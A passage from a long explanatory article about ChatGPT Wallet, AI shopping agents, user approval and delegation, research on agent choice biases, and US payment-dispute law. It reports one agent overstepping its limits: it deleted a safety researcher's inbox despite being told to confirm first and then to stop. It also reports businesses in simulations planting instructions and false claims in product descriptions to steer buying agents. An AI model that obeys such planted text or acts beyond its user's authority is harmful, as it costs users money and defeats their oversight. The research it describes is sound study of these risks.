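TechInformed noticed after the retreat that OpenAI's developer pages also still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners, and in July the pages still contained instructions for checkout sessions and payments. However, instructions can stay online after shops have stopped using them. OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* is clearer about ordinary users and states that they check out on the merchant's own online store.

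"Retired" therefore fairly describes the original product, the Buy button on ordinary listings. OpenAI kept purchases inside ChatGPT but moved them to retailers' apps.

Shops still use ACP, but now mostly to send OpenAI their catalogues and promotions. By March, Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had connected to it for this purpose, while Shopify supplied its merchants' product data automatically. Constantin reports that OpenAI's advice to businesses at the launch of Wallet also covers product feeds. A shop that built a feed for Instant Checkout can probably still use it.

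### The two systems side by side

In the table, the seller of record is the business that officially makes the sale and takes the payment.

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Who must integrate | The shop, or a platform such as Etsy or Shopify on its behalf | Nobody in principle, though the shop may have to adjust its security settings |
| Where the order is placed | In the ChatGPT conversation, through a session on the shop's system | At the shop's own checkout, or through a plugin |
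| Who issues the token | The shop's payment provider, such as Stripe | The card network |
| Seller of record | The shop | The shop |
| Which merchants are reachable | Connected ones only, chiefly Etsy sellers, Walmart and a few Shopify merchants | In principle, any online shop that accepts the user's card and lets the agent in |
| What the merchant pays | Card processing plus OpenAI's fee, 4 per cent for Shopify merchants | Card processing, with no fee to OpenAI for now |
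| What can block a sale | A missing connection, outdated product data, the shop's risk check or the issuer | A bot firewall, a shop's ban on agents, a mistake by the agent, the fraud filter or the issuer |

### Which problems Wallet solves

Wallet removes the need to sign up shops one by one. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, The Next Web wrote that agents could in principle buy at more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa. A dot can reach fewer than that, since many of those locations are physical shops and some online businesses refuse agents. Amazon doesn't let agents buy on its platform, even though it announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February, and United Airlines said two days before Wallet's launch that it would block them from booking tickets.

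The 4 per cent fee is gone, so a shop no longer has to decide whether a sale through ChatGPT is worth the extra charge. OpenAI could still introduce a fee later.

Wallet also deals with most of the complaints about the checkout itself. A dot can put five items in one cart, enter a coupon and choose store pick-up, if the shop's website allows it. Using loyalty points is harder, because the dot may have to sign in to the customer's account. It may also have to sign in for the customers Danker described, who already have other items in their Walmart cart.

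Product data should also improve because the dot reads the price and stock on the shop's website when it places the order. An outdated product feed therefore matters less, although the dot can still misread the page.

With Wallet, a shop may not be told that an order comes from ChatGPT, so the order can look like fraud. Instant Checkout largely avoided this problem. Connected shops had agreed to take orders from ChatGPT, which identified itself with a key that the shop recognised and signed its messages.

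Retailers get only part of the control they wanted. The purchase happens on their own site, with their own prices and delivery options, but a dot looking for one coffee grinder will probably ignore the matching mugs. The shop also can't see the conversation in which Nora compared its grinder with three others.

Wallet does least to change people's habit of paying elsewhere. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, described Wallet to CNBC as the "next step" for someone who has found something they are excited to buy, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI had hoped Instant Checkout would play much the same role.

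Instant Checkout's Buy button saved people from typing in their details, which Apple Pay and saved cards already do. A dot can also compare shops, fill a large cart and look for a delivery date that suits the user, which could help a lot with a long grocery list. But if Nora has already picked her grinder, she can pay on the shop's website in less than a minute, and the dot may not save her any time.

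## Approving every purchase or delegating in advance

Wallet currently requires the user to approve each purchase, as in Nora's order for the coffee grinder. OpenAI expects to add delegation, in which the user sets limits in advance and the agent buys within them without asking again. In the statement Steele quotes, the company mentions limits on spending, purchase categories and time periods, but gives no date for adding delegation.

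Suppose Nora now needs beans for her grinder. With per-purchase approval, her dot asks her before each order. With delegation, she could tell it to buy coffee for up to $60 per order until the end of March, and it would order the beans without asking her again.

OpenAI says it would add "enhanced safeguards" to these purchases, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user has authorised. Nora would probably confirm the limits once with Face ID instead of confirming each order, though OpenAI hasn't explained how this would work.

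The spending caps, shop restrictions and approval rules that Visa described in June would also let users combine the two approaches. Nora could let her dot buy coffee on its own but have it ask before buying anything else.

Quartz reports an example from Visa's Jack Forestell in which a person asks ChatGPT to find wireless headphones for under $150, and the AI picks a pair and buys it without asking again. The person has set the kind of product and the maximum price, leaving the agent to choose the brand, the shop and, indirectly, the return terms.

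### What an approval screen leaves out

The approval screen shows Nora the order, including the item, the total and the card, so she can compare it with what she asked for. If the dot has put two grinders in the cart or picked her old address, she has a good chance of noticing.

The screen shows her only the offer that the dot chose, so if another shop sells the same grinder for $20 less, she can't tell from the screen. The dot won't have found the cheaper offer either if it never opened that shop's page.

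Wallet's approval screen probably also leaves out return terms, since the published descriptions of it don't mention them. A grinder that Nora can return within 30 days may look the same as one she can't return at all. OpenAI asks developers to supply links to the terms and refund policy, along with the items and totals, for a different payment screen that shops can open from their own apps in ChatGPT. The same links would be useful in Wallet.

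Nora also can't tell from the screen whether the seller is genuine. A fake shop can have a convincing name and a reasonable price, and Face ID only confirms who is approving the payment. If she doesn't know the shop, she would be wise to look it up and read its returns page before approving.

She could also ask the dot for the return terms and the next two best offers. This is quicker, but the answer comes from the agent that made the choice. If it misread the page, it may repeat the mistake in its answer.

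### How well people check an agent's work

An approval step protects people only if they reject bad requests. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports the most relevant test, an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands.

All participants saw the same 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The last group set each of four rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

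| | Approved every action | AI model reviewed first | Set rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |

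The people who had to approve each action did best, but about a third of them still bought the lounge pass. They let through 94 per cent of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing more of everything.

The rules did badly mainly because people hardly used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then often said yes when asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. It isn't clear why this group said yes more often than the others.

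No real money was at stake, and about two minutes of decisions can't show what happens after months of approvals. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The result is still a useful warning about delegation menus, because 31 of the 35 people chose "Ask me before spending money", which is the same as approving each purchase. Participants in all three groups also reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how many bad purchases a person will stop.

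A better screen may help less than people hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that used a web browser. In the first study, people used the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shop's cart, and eight of nine completed attempts succeeded. In the failed attempt, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the cart contained only two.

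People did much worse when they had to check a calculation. When they asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. A cart is easier to check because the user can see what is in it, while a claim such as "this is the cheapest option" depends on steps that the user hasn't seen.

The team then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were very small, and participants in the first worked at a large technology company and already knew about agents, so ordinary shoppers may well do worse.

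#### Approval fatigue

People who have to confirm many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases, the request didn't explain what the action would do.

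A collection of accidents can't show how often approval prevents one. Wallet's users are also in a very different position for now, because somebody who buys three things a week through a dot has time to read three approval screens. Fatigue becomes a more serious problem if agents start making many small purchases, such as groceries or computing power for a coding job.

If Nora approves 50 orders in a row, OpenAI can't conclude from this alone that she wants her dot to buy without her, or that she trusts it to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

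*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This works well for a long research task, where the user can stop an agent that is going the wrong way, but less well for shopping, because a payment takes seconds. By the time Nora sees the order, she may have to cancel it or send the goods back.

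### What shopping agents choose

An agent's shopping habits matter even when the user approves every purchase, because they determine which product reaches the approval screen. They matter more when the user delegates in advance, because nobody checks the choice before the agent pays.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested these habits in a mock online shop. A page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for things like toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The team created 500 versions for each category, shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose what to buy.

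All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but they also reacted strongly to labels. The table shows how labels change how often a model chooses a product it would otherwise pick 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

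These figures come from a standard statistical model of choice, in which each feature raises or lowers a product's score. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" adds 1.06, which multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.89 gives odds of 0.321, or a 24.3 per cent chance.

A product's position on the page also affected how often the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and about five times as often when the same product was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

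When the products were identical except that one cost slightly less, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. Sellers could also exploit the models' preferences. The team had another AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In a quarter of the tests, this significantly raised the product's share of sales, by as much as 23.6 percentage points for a phone case.

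The default instruction in these tests told the models that the customer had no particular requirements. When the team specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always chose a product that matched. Asking a model to prioritise price also made it more sensitive to price. So Nora can expect better results from "the cheapest burr grinder with at least 4.5 stars" than from "a good grinder".

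In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied markets where customers' AI agents looked for Mexican food or building work, and businesses' AI agents answered their questions and made offers. The largest markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

The team measured each customer's benefit as the value of having the request met, minus the price. The value was zero if anything the customer had asked for was missing. A $12 meal worth $20 to the customer therefore gave a benefit of $8, while the wrong meal at the same price meant a loss of $12.

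The agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so this wasn't its best performance.

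Some businesses in the simulation made false claims about awards or customer numbers, or used their descriptions to try to give the agents new instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller models often paid the businesses that did it. The stronger models also showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, unlike the models in the mock shop. Position bias therefore seems to depend on how products are shown to an agent as well as on the model.

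#### How much a sales phrase is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, October 2026) measures this kind of influence as a price difference. The researchers showed AI models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications. They added one sentence to one product's description and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

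For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth about 13 per cent of the price, or $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth about 20 per cent, but less than 2 per cent when it appeared on a coffee machine. "Only a few left in stock" was also worth less than 2 per cent.

The models differed a great deal. For the Claude Sonnet model in the study, the best-seller sentence was worth 1.8 per cent and the experts' recommendation 1.6 per cent. The team also tested Jev, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of the phrases had little effect on it, but a claim of more than 100,000 customers was worth about 15 per cent.

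A best-seller claim may be informative, so a model that pays a little more for a product with one isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the seller wrote the claim, and the models had no way to check it. A shopper who sees only the approval screen wouldn't know that the claim had influenced the choice.

The study ran 113,472 trials but covers only six pairs of products in each of two categories. Its main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is much older than dots, so the percentages may not hold for an agent that uses Wallet. The stronger models in *Magentic Marketplace* were already much harder to manipulate than GPT-4o. But it is probably still true that each model has its own weaknesses and that an update can suddenly change them. Nora could delegate her coffee orders in January after watching her dot choose well, and an update in February could change how it chooses.

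### The argument that approval won't last

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, thinks that approval for every purchase will and should disappear. The argument that Wagman makes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) runs roughly like this:

1. An agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent".
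2. Approval will therefore move from the transaction to the instruction. Users will approve what they want the agent to do, and no longer each payment.
3. Payment systems assume that a person decides, at the moment of payment, to buy this particular thing. Delegation removes that assumption.
4. Today's systems can verify that a user allowed an agent to spend money, but not that the agent used good judgement.
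5. The industry therefore needs mandates that capture what the user wants, rules on who bears the loss, and a duty of loyalty for agents.

The comparison with a checkout button is the weakest part of the argument, because a dot also reads 20 product pages, compares delivery dates and fills the cart. If it spends half an hour on this and Nora then approves the purchase with Face ID in ten seconds, the dot has still done nearly all the work.

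Wagman has a better case when purchases are small and frequent, or when timing matters. Having to confirm every coffee order is a nuisance. If the headphones somebody wants drop below $150 at 3 a.m. and sell out by 6 a.m., an agent that has to wait for approval will miss them.

To show what can go wrong, Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent has quietly removed the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every business delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is not what they asked for.

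This is a good argument for better mandates and for keeping approval until they exist. A parent who sees the flight dates before paying has a decent chance of noticing the wrong weekend. They are more likely to overlook the missing bags and the distance to the beach, which may not appear on the screen.

Wagman's prediction may still come true, as OpenAI also expects users to delegate. Most people in Yan's experiment wanted an agent to ask before spending money, but they had never used one that bought things for them every week, so their preferences could change.

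For now, it makes sense to delegate only purchases the user can easily undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, and the same idea works for shopping. If Wallet adds delegation, Nora could start with the coffee she always buys from a shop she knows. She would still approve flights, other non-refundable purchases and anything from a new seller herself.

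### What a spending limit can do

Spending limits are the easiest part of delegation to understand, but they are also easy to get wrong. If Nora sets only a limit of $60 per order, her total spending is still unlimited, because the dot could place ten orders in an afternoon.

She then limits the dot to one order a day. Over 30 days it can spend up to 30 × $60 = $1,800, far more than she meant to allow for coffee. If she adds a $250 limit for the same 30 days, she can lose at most $250.

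| Nora's limits | Most the dot can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|
| $60 per order | No maximum |
| $60 per order and one order a day | $1,800 |
| $60 per order, one order a day and $250 in total | $250 |

When a limit resets also matters. If the $250 limit applies to each calendar month, the dot could follow every rule and still spend $500 of Nora's money in ten days, with $250 in the last five days of March and another $250 in the first five days of April.

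The total limit caps how much money Nora can lose, but it doesn't ensure that the dot buys the right coffee. She could lose less with a $250 limit than with an $1,800 limit, but the dot could still place four $60 orders of decaf, which she doesn't want to drink.

A limit on categories is harder to enforce than a limit on amounts. Card networks normally don't see the items in an order, so Visa couldn't stop the dot from buying a $55 kettle at the coffee shop. To enforce a coffee-only rule, OpenAI or the shop would have to check the cart.

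It also matters whether Nora's limit is an instruction to the agent or a block the agent can't get past. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If the card network stores the $60 limit with the payment token, the network can refuse a larger charge whatever the agent does.

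Even a firm block works only if the software recognises what it should block. Yan also built a program that used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending or deleting. In a simulation with "never" rules, the program missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Yan deliberately included difficult cases, so errors may be rarer in everyday use. But "household goods" is also a vague category, and someone has to decide whether it includes a $200 espresso machine.

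### What a signed mandate proves

A mandate is a verifiable record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and on what conditions. The best-known mandate system is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to Bansal and colleagues, Google developed it with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user asked for and approved.

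Suppose Nora's mandate allows "coffee beans, up to $60 per order and $250 in March, no subscriptions". In its simplest form, a digital signature would work like this:

1. Nora's phone holds a secret key. When she approves the mandate, the phone combines the key with the text to calculate a signature.
2. The dot sends the mandate and the signature to the shop or its payment provider.
3. The recipient checks them with Nora's public key. This key can verify her signatures but can't create new ones.
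4. If anyone has changed $60 to $600, the signature no longer matches the text, and the check fails.

The signature is strong evidence that somebody with access to Nora's key approved exactly these words. If the dot later spends $90 on a single order, she can prove that her limit was $60. The shop can show that she authorised an agent to buy coffee.

But the signature can't prove that the agent understood Nora. If she wants beans for espresso and the dot spends $58 on a light roast for filter coffee, the order still fits the mandate. The signature also can't prove that she read the text before she approved it. As Wagman points out, it can't show that the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

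Wagman therefore wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept, and when the agent has to ask. One of her examples is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A rule like this would be fairly easy to check if shops stated their refund terms in a form that software can read.

Other wishes are much harder to turn into rules. A family may prefer a hotel near the beach, but a rule would also have to specify how much more they would pay for it and whether a ten-minute walk counts as near. As they put more of their intentions into the mandate, it takes longer to write and the agent has more to interpret. Writing a detailed mandate may be worth the trouble for a $5,000 holiday, but it is hardly worth it for a cup of coffee.

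A detailed mandate can also weaken the buyer's position. If a shop's agent can read that Nora would pay up to $60, it has little reason to offer her the beans for $45. Wagman recognises this problem and wants businesses to check the relevant conditions without seeing more of the user's private instructions than necessary. The shop would need to learn only that its price is within Nora's limit.

It is unclear whether OpenAI signs Wallet's approval records in this way. Such a record covers one order that Nora has seen, which is easier than covering orders that don't exist yet, as a mandate for March must.

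### Whose interests the agent serves

A duty of loyalty would require an agent to act in its user's interest even when somebody else would pay for a different choice. Wagman compares this to the rules for brokers and financial advisers, who have to disclose certain conflicts and may have to act in the client's best interest. If OpenAI starts taking a cut of Wallet purchases, or if shops can pay for better placement, a dot could have a reason, unknown to Nora, to prefer one coffee shop over another.

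There is some evidence that an AI assistant can steer shoppers towards sponsored products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. People chose these books much more often when an AI assistant actively promoted them in conversation than when they only appeared prominently in ordinary search results.

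Whether the shoppers were worse off is less clear. The researchers also compared how many people in each group would rather keep their book than take a dollar, and found no significant difference. But the study used cheap eBooks, and a bad choice of flight or washing machine would cost much more.

Approving each purchase offers little protection here, because the people in these experiments chose the sponsored books themselves. If a dot has persuaded Nora that the more expensive grinder is better, she will gladly approve it with Face ID. A duty of loyalty would therefore be useful even if OpenAI never introduced delegation.

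Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves and how it discloses paid influence, as well as independent checks that it follows the user's mandate. Such checks could work like the experiments with mock shops, where a tester changes one thing about a product, leaves everything else the same and sees whether the agent's choice changes. Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or outside evaluators publish the results for each model, including how it reacts to position, price and labels.

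Outsiders can put a "Sponsored" label on a grinder in a mock shop, but they can't test for real payments they don't know about. Only OpenAI and the shops would know which businesses were paying for better treatment, so independent tests would work only if OpenAI also had to disclose who pays it and for what.

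## What to do when an agent buys the wrong thing

If Nora's coffee grinder never arrives, or is the wrong one, she can ask the shop for a refund and, if that fails, dispute the charge with her card issuer. Her chances of getting her money back depend on what went wrong.

| What happened | Whom to contact first | Chances of getting the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved the charge | The issuer | Very good |
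| The goods never arrive or are defective | The shop, then the issuer | Good |
| The order differs from the approval screen | The shop, then the issuer | Good if the shop made the mistake, less certain if the agent did |
| The user approved the order and received it, but had asked for something else | The shop | Mostly a matter of the shop's return policy |

### Shop first, then the issuer

An order is easiest to undo before it ships, so Nora should write to the shop as soon as she notices a problem. According to Park, the shop handles cancellations and refunds for Wallet purchases, and the card issuer handles disputes. But if Nora never approved the charge, she should report it to her bank at once, because a thief may still have her card number.

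Before contacting anyone, Nora should save her original request to the dot, a screenshot of the approval screen and the shop's order confirmation. Comparing them shows where the mistake happened. If the request and the approval screen differ, the dot chose the wrong item and Nora missed it. If the approval screen and the confirmation differ, the order changed after she approved it. If the confirmation is right but the parcel is wrong, the shop packed the wrong item.

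Nora can use the approval record to prove that she agreed to buy only one grinder, for $129.40, and the shop can use it to prove that she saw the model and price before she pressed Approve. It is unclear whether the shop or the bank can get the record from OpenAI, which is a good reason for Nora to keep her own copy.

OpenAI can do less for Nora than the shop or the bank can, because it didn't sell her the grinder. The form on its help page *Report Fraudulent ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* covers only payments to OpenAI. Nora can still report the dot's mistake to OpenAI's support, but she shouldn't wait for a reply before contacting the issuer.

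The issuer's deadline matters more. For US credit cards, Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, gives Nora 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send the issuer a written notice of a billing error. A phone call alone is not enough to secure this right. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and finish its investigation within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Nora can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The card networks often allow more time, but Nora could miss the 60-day deadline if the shop keeps asking for another week.

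### A charge nobody approved

Suppose a $400 charge from a jeweller appears on Nora's statement, and she never saw an approval request for it. Someone may have stolen a token that still worked or added her card to another account. The $50 limit on her loss applies if the use was unauthorised. Under Regulation Z, that means the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so, and Nora got no benefit from it.

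The three kinds of authority matter once an agent is involved. Nora gives *actual* authority when she tells someone to buy a grinder. *Implied* authority covers what goes with that, such as paying for delivery. *Apparent* authority exists when her behaviour gives other people good reason to believe that someone is allowed to use her card. If she lends her card to her brother for petrol and he buys a games console, the bank may well treat the console as authorised because she gave him the card.

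A dot that exceeds its instructions is in much the same position as the brother. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, concludes that the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. If you told the dot to spend no more than $60 and it spent more, you therefore have a weak basis for a fraud claim.

For now, Nora has a better argument with Wallet because her approval covers only a single order. If she didn't approve the order from the jeweller, the dot probably had no authority to buy there. Her case would be weaker if the dot had used a card saved in one of her shop accounts.

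### Goods that never arrive or don't work

Buying through an agent makes little difference when an order doesn't arrive. If the grinder doesn't come and the shop won't refund Nora, she can dispute the charge because the shop did not deliver the goods as agreed. She can do the same if the shop is fake, even though she approved the payment with Face ID.

Defective goods are covered too, at least in practice, but a complaint about quality no longer counts as a billing error under Regulation Z once the customer has accepted the goods. A separate rule lets the customer refuse to pay the issuer for them, but only if the purchase cost more than $50 and the customer has first tried to settle the matter with the shop. The sale must generally also have taken place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of home, a requirement that can be hard to apply to an online order.

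The networks' chargeback rules have no 100-mile limit, so most people with a broken grinder never need to argue about distance. They do need to show the fault, for example with photographs and the shop's reply.

### An order that differs from the approved screen

If Nora approved one burr grinder and the shop confirmed that order but sent a blade grinder, the shop has to correct the mistake. If it refuses, she can dispute the charge, since Regulation Z treats delivery of different goods or the wrong quantity as a billing error. She can also dispute the difference if the shop charged more than the agreed total.

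The case is harder if the dot made the change. Suppose the approval screen showed one grinder, but the dot clicked twice, and the shop received an order for two and sent both. Under the Wallet terms the dot had no permission to buy the second grinder, but the shop could reply that it had every reason to trust the order.

In June, Visa's Jack Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that in a disputed agent purchase, Visa would ask whether the consumer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly, as it does in any other dispute. He added that things might change if both had done their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem." Visa hopes to prevent such cases with better data, but Forestell did not say who pays when one occurs.

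Nora's simplest option is to return the second grinder unopened. If the shop refuses, she can show the bank that she approved only one. She would have a strong case, but the published rules don't guarantee that she would win.

### An approved order that was not what the user wanted

Suppose Nora asked for a quiet grinder, the dot chose a loud one, and she approved it without noticing the mistake. The shop described it honestly and delivered it on time. She has no fraud or delivery claim, and the approval record counts against her. US law gives customers no general right to return an online purchase just because they changed their minds, so she depends on the shop's return policy.

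If the grinder matched the shop's product page, it would be dishonest for her to tell the bank that it was "not as described", and the shop could use that page to contest the claim. Goodwin warns merchants about such claims, calling them buyer's remorse presented as a Regulation Z dispute. A shop with too many chargebacks may face penalties or lose its payment provider.

Some bad purchases fall between a poor choice and a purchase the user never authorised. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set, but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, even if unwritten. That argument is reasonable, but it is a complaint about the agent, because the airline sold a valid ticket.

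### What OpenAI accepts responsibility for

OpenAI's general *Service terms* (2026) require users to monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the financial institution or payment provider. Users must also give appropriate guidance on purchases, and they are responsible for the actions of their dots, including "transactions made on your behalf." The section on dots doesn't promise compensation if a dot misreads a request.

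This wording is older than Wallet. The change log in ConductAtlas' *Apps Used At Own Risk* dates it to September 30, the day after OpenAI introduced dots. The separate ChatGPT Wallet terms also cover Wallet purchases, so a user could argue that OpenAI had broken its own rules if their dot failed to ask again after an important change.

The argument would be hard to pursue. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's terms of use require individual binding arbitration instead of court proceedings or class actions. Users can opt out only within 30 days of creating their account, so many no longer can. Few would start an arbitration over a $129.40 grinder, although some might over a $5,000 holiday.

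The terms are a contract between Nora and OpenAI, so they don't reduce what her bank owes her under Regulation Z. The clause "You are responsible for transactions" doesn't require her to accept a charge that a thief made.

According to State of AI, an anonymous website, American Express launched a programme called Agent Purchase Protection in April. Cardholders whose agent bought the wrong thing through Wallet can ask American Express whether the programme covers them.

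### If debit cards become eligible

In mid-November, Wallet accepted only credit cards. If OpenAI adds debit cards, purchases made with them will come under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and in several ways protects users less than the credit card rules do.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| When use is unauthorised | The person had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit | The person had no actual authority, and the consumer got no benefit |
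| If the user gave an agent access and it went too far | Arguably authorised | Presumed authorised, unless the user had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments |
| The most a user can lose to unauthorised use | $50 | $50 after a quick report of a lost or stolen card, up to $500 after a slower one, and possibly more if the user ignores a statement for 60 days |
| Right to dispute goods not delivered as agreed | Yes | Not in the regulation, though network rules may help |

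The debit definition, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's 2021 note on banks' duties, mentions only actual authority, which makes it look more generous. But it has an exception for people who give someone else the means to pay. Goodwin reads that exception as covering agents, even when they do something the user never intended.

State of AI points out, however, that no court has decided whether the exception applies to AI agents. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software to merchants, notes that Regulation E doesn't settle whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI agents could greatly increase what banks have to pay under the regulation.

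Goodwin's reading seems the safer one to plan for when the user knowingly connected the agent, but the case is different if a criminal takes the agent over. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, treat certain transfers as unauthorised if a criminal made them with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by fraud. By analogy, a user whose dot followed a thief's hidden instructions would have a decent claim, although the guidance was written about people and their passwords, not agents.

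### Network rules and regulators in 2026

Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance on agent purchases in the first half of 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires a company that provides agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep detailed records. A company that follows these rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but customers can still bring claims against the company if the agent exceeded its authority.

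Regulators have added little so far. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said at an event on September 25 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Chargeflow. He also warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame, but his remarks are not a rule. Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November.

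The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for banks, isn't calling for immediate regulation either, though its white paper describes possible gaps in both payment laws.

### The $5,000 holiday

Wagman's $5,000 family holiday shows the problems these gaps can cause. The family authorised every payment, but got non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The airline's agent had also removed the checked bags from their fare.

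Suppose an agent books a family $2,800 of "non-refundable" flights for the wrong weekend. The family should check the booking the same day. US rules require airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours, if they book directly with the airline at least a week before departure. So a parent who spots the mistake that evening can probably get the $2,800 back, but if they notice it two days later, they may lose all of it.

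The hotel may allow free cancellation until shortly before the stay. If it doesn't, the family can dispute the charge only if the hotel misdescribed itself, for instance as "on the beach". The family has a real complaint against the airline about the bags if the airline's agent hid or misstated the new terms. If it listed them, the family's agent accepted a worse deal, which the airline honored.

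Any money they can't recover this way could fall on one of four parties.

The family pays by default, and its own instructions may have caused the wrong purchase. "Next weekend" can mean two different weekends, so an agent that picks the wrong one has not clearly made a mistake. With today's Wallet, a parent would also have seen each order before paying, which makes it harder to blame anyone else.

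If the family had typed the exact dates and the dot had booked different ones, OpenAI, as the agent's provider, would be the natural party to pay. The family could claim that OpenAI broke its contract or that the dot exceeded its authority. Neither payment law settles such a claim. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist, and OpenAI holds most of those records.

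**The airline or hotel** could lose the money through a chargeback, even if it did nothing wrong. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to make the agent's provider cover such losses, but smaller ones rarely have the bargaining power.

**The issuer** is the least likely to end up paying, because it can usually pass the cost of a successful dispute back to the merchant. It would have to pay if the law treated the purchase as unauthorised and the network's rules gave it no way to recover the money. Banks that worry about this can stop customers from using their cards with agents.

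Wagman's candidates also include the platform that ranked the options and the company that executed the payment. The payment company is a poor candidate because it sees the amount and the merchant but doesn't know which weekend the family wanted.

### Proposals for sharing the loss

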